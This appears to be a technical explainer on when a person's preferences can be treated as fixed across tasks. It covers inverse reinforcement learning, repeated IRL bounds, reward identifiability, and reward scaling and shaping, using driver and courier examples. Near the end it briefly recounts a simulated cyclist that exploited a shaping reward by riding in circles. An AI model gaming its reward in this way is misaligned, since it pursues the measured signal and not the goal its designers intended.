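# When a person's preferences can be assumed to stay fixed across tasks and environments

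## What it means for a person's reward parameters to stay fixed

Stationarity of preferences is the assumption that a person gives the same weight to the same features of an outcome in every task. Two research fields rely on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what people want from what they do, often so that a machine can act on their behalf. The econometrics of dynamic discrete choice, which dates from the 1980s, infers preferences from sequences of decisions, mainly to forecast how people would respond to a change such as a new tax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed both fields and found that they have converged on very similar mathematics.

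The assumption is that the weight a person gives each consideration stays the same, even if their behavior changes. A driver may go fast on an empty motorway and slowly beside a school while giving harm the same weight in both places. Both fields use the same few terms to state this exactly.

### The model of a person choosing

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the car is, how fast it is moving and who is nearby. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as braking. Transitions are the rules, usually probabilities, that determine the next state from the current state and action. An environment consists of states, actions and transitions. A policy represents the person's behaviour in the model by assigning each state an action, or a probability for each available action.

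What the person wants enters as a reward, a number for how good each state is. Giving every state its own number is impractical when there are many states, so researchers often describe a state s by a short list of measured features, φ(s), and give each feature a weight:

reward(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

The weights θ are the person's reward parameters. For the driver, the features might include minutes on the road and injuries caused, both with negative weights.

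A policy's value is the total reward the person can expect from following it, with later rewards usually discounted. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under a linear reward this value is the sum of each feature's expected total, such as minutes or injuries, multiplied by its weight in θ. The environment determines which combinations of minutes and injuries are attainable, and the weights rank those combinations. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

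Ordinary reinforcement learning works out good behaviour from a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested motorway. Its designers could use recordings of human drivers on entry ramps to infer how a typical driver trades speed against safety.

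People do not choose the best action every time, and a model that expects them to will break on the first lapse. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice model, which Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe as standard. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the same policy. The probability of choosing a is

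P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The precision β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the best action almost without fail.

Both fields use this formula but interpret its randomness differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, it usually represents error or a deliberate mixing of actions. Economists assume that the person always picks the best action but responds to passing considerations that the observer cannot see, which Rawat and Rust call preference shocks. (They write the size of the noise as σ, which is 1/β here, and use β for the discount factor.) On the economists' reading, part of the person's preferences varies from moment to moment, while the systematic part, θ, stays fixed.

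### The same θ in every task

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) state the assumption most cleanly in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A task is an environment together with a task reward R, which is a goal or payment specific to that task. In each task the person acts on the sum θ + R. The starting point, the transitions and R may all differ between tasks, while θ is intrinsic to the person and "remains the same across all tasks". In their example, which is also about driving, R might reward a car for completing a parallel park, while θ holds the principles of good driving that apply everywhere, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other vehicles. A car that pursued only R might block in other cars when it parked.

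A fixed θ can produce opposite behaviour in different environments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver counts one injury as equivalent to 100,000 lost minutes. On an empty motorway, going fast saves half a minute and adds a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. That risk is equivalent to losing 0.1 minutes, so going fast is better by 0.4 minutes. Past a school, going fast also saves half a minute but adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury. That risk is equivalent to losing 10 minutes, so going fast is worse by 9.5 minutes. The driver goes fast on the motorway and slows down at the school, with the same weights on time and injury in both places. Only the probability that speed leads to injury differs, and that probability is part of the transitions.

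The word "stationarity" has two other established uses in related work, and neither is the assumption discussed here. Giles and Chan call a person stationary when the person's policy does not change over time, which is a claim about behaviour and not about θ. In the study of choice over time, stationarity is a postulate from Koopmans (1960), *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. As Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) formulate it in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, if two consumption plans begin with the same item, dropping that item and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which plan the person prefers. The closest property to our assumption in that literature is one that Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes from Koopmans's and names time invariance. It holds when a person ranks the same sums at the same delays in the same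 way whatever the calendar date.

### Four reasons why behaviour changes

When a person acts differently in two tasks, the model allows four explanations. Only one of them, that the person's reward parameters differ between the tasks, contradicts stationarity.

The options or the transitions may differ, as in the example of the motorway and the school. Other examples are a road closure that removes a route from the list and an employer's bonus for early arrival, which enters through R.

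The person may hold different beliefs. People act on the transitions they expect, which may differ from the real ones. A driver new to the district who does not know there is a school round the corner will take the corner fast, even if they care about children as much as anyone does. Weight and believed risk enter the decision only as a product, so an observer cannot separate them by watching the choice. With the numbers above, a driver who speeds past the school may value an injury at less than 5,000 minutes, or may hold the original weight of 100,000 and believe the added risk is below one in 200,000.

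Separating preferences from beliefs requires outside information about one of them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues in which the reward is hardly in doubt, since a server gains only by winning the game. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what the servers believed about where to aim, and they attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Such cases are unusual. More often, researchers assume that beliefs match the true probabilities (economists call this rational expectations) and attribute whatever those beliefs don't explain to preferences.

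The precision of a person's choices, β, may change while the reward weights stay the same. With reward measured in minutes and β at 1, the same driver speeds past the school about once in 13,000 passes. If tiredness or distraction lowered β to 0.1, the driver would speed on about 28 passes in 100. An observer who still assumed that β was 1 would attribute the new behaviour to a change in θ, and conclude that the driver now values avoiding an injury at 14,500 minutes, down from 100,000.

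Finally, θ itself may differ, and this is the case that violates the assumption. An angry driver may care less about hurting people. If the weight on an injury falls to 1,000 minutes, the risk at the school counts for only a tenth of a minute. Speeding past it is then the better choice given the driver's preferences, even though the driver has accurate beliefs and makes no error.

Whether θ has changed can depend on which features the observer uses. For a driver who is late for an appointment, each minute suddenly matters more. If the observer describes this as a heavier weight on minutes, θ has changed. The observer could instead add a feature, minutes late, that has its own constant weight and was zero on all the earlier trips, which would describe the same trip without a change in θ. Stationarity is therefore always a claim about a person and a list of features together, and a failure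 under one list may disappear under a better one. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds a method on this idea, in which context alters how much a feature matters while the underlying preference stays fixed.

An observer who can freely adjust the beliefs, precision and features attributed to a person can reconcile almost any behaviour with a fixed θ, while holding all three constant makes preferences appear to shift everywhere. In a problem with ten states and two actions, for example, a complete record of behaviour supplies ten independent choice probabilities, but the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind that behaviour come to about two hundred unknown numbers by Rawat and Rust's count. A test of stationarity therefore needs enough assumptions or outside measurements to make up the difference, and its result is only as reliable as those assumptions and measurements.

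### Why anyone assumes it

The practical reason to treat reward parameters as fixed is to use what is learned in one environment in another. Arora and Doshi, following an argument of Stuart Russell's, point out that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function is still usable after such a change, because a new policy can be computed from it. If the new environment has additional states, the reward function needs extending to them, but the rest still applies.

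Economic forecasting depends on the same step. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists cannot observe the effect of a cut in past data. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those buyers would do under different taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The calculation is useful only if Danes would weigh price, quality and running costs under the new taxes as they did under the old ones.

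Constancy also matters while the observer is still learning θ, because behaviour in a single task never determines it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every state doesn't change behaviour in any task. Other ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe a family of reward functions that each incorporate one environment's transition probabilities, and so predict identical behaviour in that environment but different behaviour once the transitions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer rewards from city traffic and fail to separate preferences from transitions.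 The car may drive well in the city but fail on country roads.

A natural way to resolve ambiguity about a person's reward parameters θ is to watch the person in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, and shows that a suitable choice of environments can remove the ambiguity that would remain after more observation in a single environment. The method combines the observations from all the environments, so it requires θ to be the same in each one.

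Suppose an observer knows the risks and time savings on the driver's two roads, knows that the driver shares those beliefs and makes no errors, and wants to find the weight the driver puts on an injury. The driver goes fast on the motorway, so the weight there must be below 500,000 minutes; otherwise the one-in-a-million risk would have outweighed the half minute saved. Similarly, going slowly at the school implies a weight above 5,000 minutes. If the weight is the same in both places, it lies between those two figures, and the observer can start to predict what the driver will do elsewhere. On a third road where speed again saves half a minute, the driver will go fast if the added risk is one in ten million and slowly if it is one in a thousand. If the risk is one in 100,000, the bounds are too wide to tell, and another observation would help.

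If the weight can differ on every road, the same two observations give one upper bound for the motorway and one lower bound for the school, and the observer can infer nothing from them about the third road. The observer could make a weaker assumption, for instance that the driver's weights vary from road to road but stay within a known range. That would restore some of the predictions by holding the range constant instead of the weight.

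## One fixed reward across many tasks: repeated inverse reinforcement learning

The two roads put bounds on the weight the driver gives an injury, and another well-chosen road would have narrowed the gap between them. Amin and colleagues formalized this kind of narrowing. They asked how many tasks an observer needs to find θ, or at least to act well without knowing it exactly.

In their setting, a machine performs a series of tasks for a person whose reward is θ + R. The machine is given R and everything else about the task, but not θ. The person cannot put θ into words, but can demonstrate the best behaviour in any task and recognise when the machine has done badly.

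All the tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor. In the basic version, θ is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each state. This is the earlier θ·φ(s) with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The person knows the true transitions and never makes an error, so the person's mistakes can't explain anything the machine fails to learn.

### Why one task is not enough

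A demonstration in a single task shows which policy is best there, but infinitely many values of θ make the same policy best. Suppose a person can stay in a room or go out into the corridor, R is 0 in both places, and the person stays. The room is then worth at least as much to the person as the corridor, but the difference could be 0.01 or 0.9.

More tasks can narrow this down. The only difference between two reward lists that no task can bring out, Amin and colleagues prove, is the harmless one of a constant added to every state. Take two lists θ and θ′ that differ by more than a constant, and set R = −θ′. A person with θ′ now gets a total of zero everywhere and is indifferent between all policies. A person with θ gets θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some other state i. Give this person a choice in i between staying and moving to j for good, and staying is no longer optimal.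 (The same argument shows that even doubling θ makes a difference here, because R supplies a fixed unit to measure it against.)

By convention, Amin and colleagues fix the leftover constant by setting the reward of a reference state to 0, so every other number in θ measures how much better or worse a state is than the reference.

### Finding θ by choosing the tasks

If the observer may choose the tasks, θ is easy to find. Amin and colleagues use the same simple environment every time. In each state, the person can either stay permanently or move permanently to the reference state. Only R changes from task to task, and it is always 0 in the reference state. Staying in state s shows that θ(s) is at least −R(s), and leaving shows that it is at most −R(s). The observer can therefore halve the range of possible values for θ(s) with each demonstration by setting −R(s) to the midpoint of that range.

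Here is the search for θ in one state, where its true value is 0.3. At the start, the observer knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1.

| R | θ + R | The person | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each task halves the range, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value after seven tasks and within 0.001 after ten. In general, reaching an accuracy of ε takes a number of tasks proportional to log(1/ε), written O(log(1/ε)). This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because the observer can set a different R(s) in every state and run all the searches at once. A world with a thousand states also takes seven tasks to reach an accuracy of 0.01.

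The result requires an observer who can attach any reward to any state, and few observers have that much control. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complicated proof works with R set to zero throughout if the observer can redesign the transitions instead, but this requires hardly less control.

### When θ moves during the search

The search also depends on θ staying fixed. Suppose θ falls from 0.3 to −0.2 after the second task, when the remaining range is 0 to 0.5. In the third task, with R = −0.25, the person's total is −0.45, so the person leaves and the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.25. The observer tries R = −0.125, the person leaves again, and the range keeps halving in the same way. After seven tasks the observer reports a θ of about 0.008, supposedly accurate to within 0.01, when the true value is −0.2.

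The seven answers are consistent with each other, and a person whose θ had been 0.005 all along would have given the same ones. The evidence that θ has moved lies outside the remaining range, where binary search never tests.

To find that evidence, the observer would have to recheck earlier conclusions. Repeating the task with R = 0 would reveal the change, because the person stayed the first time and would now leave. A new task with R between 0 and 0.2 would also work. At R = 0.1, for instance, the person leaves, which puts θ at −0.1 or below and contradicts the first answer. Repeating the task with R = −0.5 would not help, because the person leaves both before and after the change. An observer who trusts that θ is fixed has no reason to set any of these tasks, since the earlier answers already imply their results.

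As a safeguard, the observer can finish with two extra tasks, one just beyond each end of the final range, which brings the total from seven to nine. If both come out as expected, θ is now in or very near that range, whatever its earlier values. This does not show that θ was constant, though. If θ had fallen to 0.1 instead of −0.2, the search would have converged on 0.1 and both checks would have passed, so the observer would have the right current value without knowing that it had changed.

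A single lapse misleads the observer as much as a change in θ does. If θ stays at 0.3 but the person absent-mindedly leaves at R = −0.25, the observer rules out every value of θ above 0.25 and the search converges to 0.25. If the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, the observer needs to repeat tasks anyway, and one reversed answer is weak evidence that θ has changed. A reversal that persists over many repetitions is much stronger evidence.

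### When nobody chooses the tasks

A machine usually cannot choose its tasks. In the second setting that Amin and colleagues study, "nature" chooses them, and may choose the least helpful ones possible, so the machine cannot count on finding θ. If the same task arrives every day, for example, the machine learns nothing after the first demonstration, but it can still do perfectly well by copying that demonstration each time.

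Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes instead of measuring the error in θ. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person says nothing.

Their algorithm keeps a region of values that θ might still have, in the shape of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, in as many dimensions d as θ has unknown numbers). The machine acts as if θ were the centre of the region, c. A vector x describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state, so the policy is worth (θ + R)·x to the person. Suppose that the machine chose x and the person corrected it with x\*. Two things follow:

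(θ + R)·(x\* − x) > ε, because the person counted a mistake, and

(c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0, because x was the best policy for someone with reward c + R.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε.

Because the task reward R cancels, the mistake gives the machine a fact about θ alone. The machine can combine such facts from entirely different tasks, as long as they concern the same θ. Here, θ must lie on one side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid, so the machine discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses what is left.

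By a standard result in linear programming, this multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a loss of at least 15 per cent when d is 2 and 4 per cent when d is 10. The shrinking has to stop somewhere, because a cut never removes any point within ε/2 of the true θ. Putting the starting volume and this minimum together, Amin and colleagues get at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). With ten unknowns and an ε of 0.01 that comes to about 1,570. It is a great many compared with the seven tasks of the binary search, but it is a ceiling for an unlimited number of tasks, chosen by an adversary.

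No algorithm can avoid all mistakes in this setting. Nature can go through the components of θ one at a time and set R so that the machine has an even chance of being wrong about each. Amin and colleagues show that the number of mistakes then grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε). This number depends mostly on d, which a feature-based reward can reduce. When the reward is θ·φ(s), d is the number of features, and the bound no longer depends on the number of states.

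Real people demonstrate single runs of behaviour rather than whole policies. Amin and colleagues handle this by having the person take over from the state where the machine went wrong, since a person who started afresh might never reach it. The machine then averages a batch of corrections before cutting the region, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

A change in θ has a different effect here than in the binary search, because the person keeps checking. Suppose again that there is one unknown, and that the machine has narrowed it to between 0 and 0.5 when θ drops to −0.2. From then on, the task with R = 0 comes up every day. The machine acts on the centre of its range, 0.25, and stays. The person would now rather leave, and corrects it. The machine cuts the range to between 0 and 0.25, acts on 0.125, and stays again. It will keep staying no matter how often the person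 corrects it, because it has already ruled out everything below 0.

The designer of such a machine could at least notice that something is wrong. If θ is fixed and ε is 0.01, the proof guarantees that the range never becomes narrower than 0.01. The sixth correction leaves a range of 0.008, so one of the assumptions must be false. With ten unknowns, noticing the problem could take much longer, since only the 1,572nd mistake is certain to break the bound. Somebody also has to keep checking. Amin and colleagues suggest that the person can stop supervising once the machine has identified θ, which is safe only if θ will not change afterwards.

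### A fixed θ that still fails to transfer

A learned reward can also give bad predictions in a new task even when the person has not changed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how bad these predictions can be. In the paper, the reward for an action can depend on the state it leads to. The person's choices then depend on the average reward over the possible next states, and different sets of rewards can have the same average and so lead to the same choices.

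Suppose a driver has a shortcut that takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed, and it is equally likely to be either. The driver cares only about travel time, so the true rewards are −10 and −30, with an average of −20. A machine that sees only the driver's choices might infer the reverse, −30 for a clear shortcut and −10 for a jammed one. The average is still −20, so both versions correctly predict that the driver will prefer the shortcut to a main road worth −25.

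Now the council widens the shortcut, so it is clear nine times in ten. The shortcut's true average reward rises to −12, and the driver keeps using it. Under the machine's rewards, the average is −28, so the machine predicts that the driver will switch to the main road.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. Wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old one's, we can assign any expected reward to each action, and some reward function will produce exactly those values while still fitting everything the person did in the old environment. This holds even with unlimited data from the old environment, and even when the difference in transitions is small, like that between a simulator and the machine it simulates.

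A failed prediction can easily be mistaken for a change in the driver's preferences. To check, the observer can look for a single reward function that fits the choices from both periods. In the shortcut example, the true reward function fits both, so the failed prediction is no evidence against stationarity. No single reward function fits a person who stays at R = 0 and later leaves at R = 0, unless the person is exactly indifferent. If no fixed reward fits, then θ changed or one of the other assumptions is wrong. But a fixed reward may fit even though θ changed, as it did throughout the binary search.

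The broadest form of this result requires rewards that can differ for every combination of state, action and next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that reward can't be shifted between next states in this way if it has a simpler form, such as one that depends only on the state and the action. Other ambiguities remain.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018), which Rawat and Rust describe, shows the practical difference. Fu's team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when its reward came from a method whose inferred reward depends on the training dynamics. It developed a new, crawling gait when its reward came from a method designed to separate the reward from the dynamics. The proof behind the second method covers only a narrow case, in which the outcome of each action is certain and rewards depend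 on the state alone.

### What several environments can settle

Observing the same preferences in more than one environment removes much of this ambiguity, and the theory specifies when. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a result by Cao and colleagues (2021). People in this model choose by the Boltzmann formula, with a precision of 1/λ. Their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, but not on the next state. If an observer knows a person's choice probabilities π in one environment exactly, every reward function that explains them has the form

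r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities, γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over next states s′. The function v is the value of being in each state, and the observer may choose it freely. One environment therefore leaves one free number per state.

A second environment gives a second equation of the same form, with its own choice probabilities, transitions and v. If r is the same in both, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations whose only unknowns are the two sets of values. Rolland and colleagues show that the observer can recover r, up to the usual constant, exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 equations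 and 20 unknowns, and 19 of the equations must be independent.

Setting the two right-hand sides equal assumes stationarity, which an observer can test if there are enough actions. Ten states and three actions give 30 equations, of which at most 19 can be independent. If one reward function produced both sets of choices, the choice probabilities must therefore satisfy at least 11 further conditions. If they do not, either r differs between the environments or something else in the model is wrong, such as the assumption that λ is the same in both.

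Observing a person in a second environment adds no information about the reward if the transitions and discount factor are the same as in the first. Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments will identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of the person's actions, as the weather does. A driver's fondness for sunshine adds the same amount to every option on a given day, so it never shows in the driver's choices. This doesn't affect predictions of how the driver will drive, but it would matter if the driver could choose between a sunny town and a rainy one.

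Amin and colleagues found a related limit for an observer who can vary R but not the environment. If every policy in that environment yields the same amount of some feature, no choice of R will reveal the feature's weight. Otherwise the observer can recover θ, with accuracy that depends on how much the policies differ.

Most uses do not require the reward to be fully identified. To predict behaviour in one new environment, an observer needs to know only that all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour there. In 2022, Rolland and colleagues presented a theorem giving a condition under which a reward compatible with two experts yields an optimal policy in a third environment. Rawat and Rust cite the theorem in their August 2026 survey, where they write that "linearly independent transition matrices" across environments guarantee transfer, even if the observer cannot fully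 identify the reward.

These exact conditions are hard to apply to data because, as Rolland and colleagues warn, a small error in the estimated transitions can change the rank of a matrix. Two environments that are almost alike may also satisfy the conditions and still be nearly useless, just as an observer would learn little more about a driver from two roads with almost the same risks than from one. Rawat and Rust report that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show the rank conditions are not sufficient with finite data. The error in the reward depends on how far apart the environments' transition laws are, which they measure as angles.

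### Holding the planner fixed instead

All of these results rely on strong assumptions about how people turn their preferences into behaviour. The person in Amin and colleagues' model makes no mistakes, and the people in Rolland and colleagues' model make mistakes that follow one regular pattern. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead allowed a different reward in every task and assumed that the person's way of planning stays the same.

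They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward and an environment into a policy, including any short-sightedness, misjudged odds or random error. In one of their examples, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans well apart from random slips could conclude that the student wanted to finish late, while one who knows that people underestimate how long things take would correctly conclude that the student wanted to finish on time.

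Something has to stay fixed, because an observer who may pick any planner can make any reward fit the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018 with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Requiring one planner for many tasks rules out some of these constructions but not all, because a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like a person who minimises its negative in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

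They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people in small grid worlds, with 8,000 demonstrations for each kind. The kinds included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident people, each with and without random error. They used a neural network to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards, planned with them, and measured how much of the best possible reward this achieved. Assuming the person was optimal achieved 67 per cent on average, and assuming Boltzmann choice achieved 80 per cent. Learning the planner achieved 86 per cent without any known rewards and just under 90 per cent with them.

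However, the neural network was an imperfect planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this hurt performance far more than the added flexibility helped. An exact planning method that assumed the simulated person was optimal achieved 98 per cent when that assumption was true, compared with 87 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact method fell to 9 per cent when the person made random errors.

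Each simulated person had the same bias in every grid world, so the experiment could not show whether real people plan the same way from task to task. Shah and colleagues find it reasonable to assume the same bias across variations of one task, but they expect people to have different biases in different tasks, because people use rules of thumb specific to each domain. In their closing discussion, they call the assumption "very strong" and key to their algorithms.

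If a machine wrongly assumes that a person's bias in one task carries over to another, it can infer the wrong reward. Suppose it concludes from a student's work on papers that the student expects everything to take half as long as it does. The student then leaves home 30 minutes before a lecture, correctly expecting the drive to take 30 minutes. The machine assumes the student expected a 15-minute drive, and infers that the student wanted to arrive 15 minutes early.

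## Multiplying every reward by the same factor: a courier's choice of route

Two otherwise identical tasks have proportional rewards if every reward in one is k times its counterpart in the other, for a single positive k. The best behaviour is then the same in both tasks, so it is natural to expect a person to behave consistently across them. However, people often call rewards proportional when only the payments are proportional.

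### Why the best policy stays the same

In symbols, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is the discount factor and E stands for the expected value. If every reward grows by the factor k, the value becomes

E[kr₀ + γkr₁ + γ²kr₂ + …] = kV(π).

The gap in value between any two policies, V(π) − V(π′), therefore becomes k(V(π) − V(π′)). Since k is positive, the gap keeps its sign, so the ranking of policies, including the best one, stays the same. The ratios between gaps don't change either. If k were 0, the person would be indifferent between all policies, and a negative k would reverse the ranking.

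This proof doesn't depend on the transitions or the discount factor, so it holds in every environment. Some other changes to the rewards leave behaviour the same only in certain environments.

### Adding a constant

If a task never ends and has a discount factor γ below 1, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every policy gains the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, every policy gains 10. The tasks in repeated inverse reinforcement learning are of this kind, so adding a constant made no difference there.

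In a task that ends, adding a constant to every reward changes the total by an amount that depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose a courier loses 1 for every street on the way home, and can get home by three streets or by five. The totals are −3 and −5, so the shorter way is better. Adding 2 for every street makes the totals 3 and 5, so the longer way is now better, and circling the block forever would be better still. Multiplying the original rewards by 10 gives −30 and −50, so the shorter way is still better. Adding a constant also leaves the best policy unchanged if every policy takes the same number of steps.

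This can mislead a machine that learns rewards by asking people to compare stretches of behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward changes the totals for two equally long stretches by the same amount, so people's answers can't reveal the constant. But as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out, the constant often changes which policies are best when tasks vary in length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat a finished task as continuing for ever in a state where the reward is 0, so that the machine can measure the other rewards against that fixed zero.

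### What potential-based shaping preserves

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless additions. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole run of behaviour, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

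because every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In an endless discounted task, what remains at the far end shrinks to nothing. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of 0. Either way, all policies that start from the same state change by the same amount, whatever route they take afterwards.

The optimal policy is therefore still optimal. The gaps between policies also keep their size, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). The constant causes trouble in tasks that end because the final state would need both that potential and a potential of 0.

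Engineers use shaping to help a machine learn faster, by rewarding it for progress as well as for success. Klassen quotes a report by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who were training a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting a reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal. If they had instead rewarded changes in a potential that rises towards the goal, the cyclist would have lost as much riding away as it gained riding towards it. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged, and that any other addition may make a worse policy look best unless more is known about the environment.

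Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. Moving reward in this way depends on the transitions, as in the case of the widened shortcut, and shaping depends on the discount factor, but scaling depends on neither. An observer who is wrong only about the reward function's scale can therefore predict the best policy in any environment.

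### The courier and the garden

The guarantee covers the whole reward, and a payment may be only part of it. Suppose a courier has two routes to an address. The fast route pays 10 but crosses someone's garden, which the courier dislikes doing. The slow route pays 6 and crosses no gardens. In the earlier notation, the payments are the task reward R, φ is the number of gardens crossed, and the courier's θ is −5 per garden.

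| | Fast route | Slow route | The courier goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | slow |
| Pay alone times 10 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 60 | fast |
| Pay and dislike times 10 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 60 | slow |

In the middle row, the courier changes route although θ has not changed. The courier minds crossing the garden exactly as much as before, but the extra pay for doing so has risen from 4 to 40. If pay is multiplied by k, the fast route is better when 10k − 5 exceeds 6k, so any rise of more than 25 per cent is enough to change the courier's choice.

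An observer who assumes a fixed θ can learn from both choices. The slow choice at the original rates shows that the courier would need more than 4 to cross the garden, and the fast choice at the higher rates shows that 40 is enough. Both fit a dislike of 5. An observer who records pay as a share of the best rate on offer would see the routes pay 1 and 0.6 in both tasks, and would wrongly conclude that the courier's dislike had fallen from more than 0.4 to less than 0.4, when only its size relative to the pay had fallen.

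In the bottom row, the dislike has grown along with the pay. This can happen in two ways while θ stays fixed. First, the feature can grow. On a round of ten such deliveries, the fast route crosses ten gardens at −5 each, for a total of −50 (provided the tenth is as unpleasant as the first). Second, the units can change. If a new currency is worth a tenth of the old one, the same pay is written as 100 and 60, and the same dislike as −50.

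It would be different if there were still one garden, the pay were really ten times higher, and the courier acted as if crossing the garden cost 50. A person who judged every payment against the best rate available might do this. The courier would still go slow, but θ would have changed from −5 to −50.

The courier's choice can stay the same even if pay and dislike grow by somewhat different factors. If pay rises tenfold, the courier still takes the slow route as long as the dislike grows more than eightfold. At exactly eightfold, the two routes are equal, because the fast route is worth 100 − 40 = 60. The closer two options are in value, the less the factors can differ before the choice changes.

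### How often the courier goes fast

A courier who sometimes takes the worse route will change behaviour even when everything grows in proportion. Under the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, the chance of going fast at the original rewards is

1 / (1 + exp(6 − 5)) = 0.27.

With pay and dislike both ten times as large, it is

1 / (1 + exp(60 − 50)) ≈ 0.00005,

or about once in 22,000 deliveries. The slow route is still the better one, but choosing wrongly now costs 10 instead of 1, and the randomness in the courier's choices has not grown to match.

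Whether it should grow depends on what the randomness represents. If it represents passing considerations, such as a sore knee or a sudden shower, those matter as much as before, so larger stakes will outweigh them. If only the currency has changed, the courier must still take the fast route on 27 trips in 100. The formula gives this answer only if β falls from 1 to 0.1, because β is a precision per unit of money, and 1 per old unit is the same as 0.1 per new unit.

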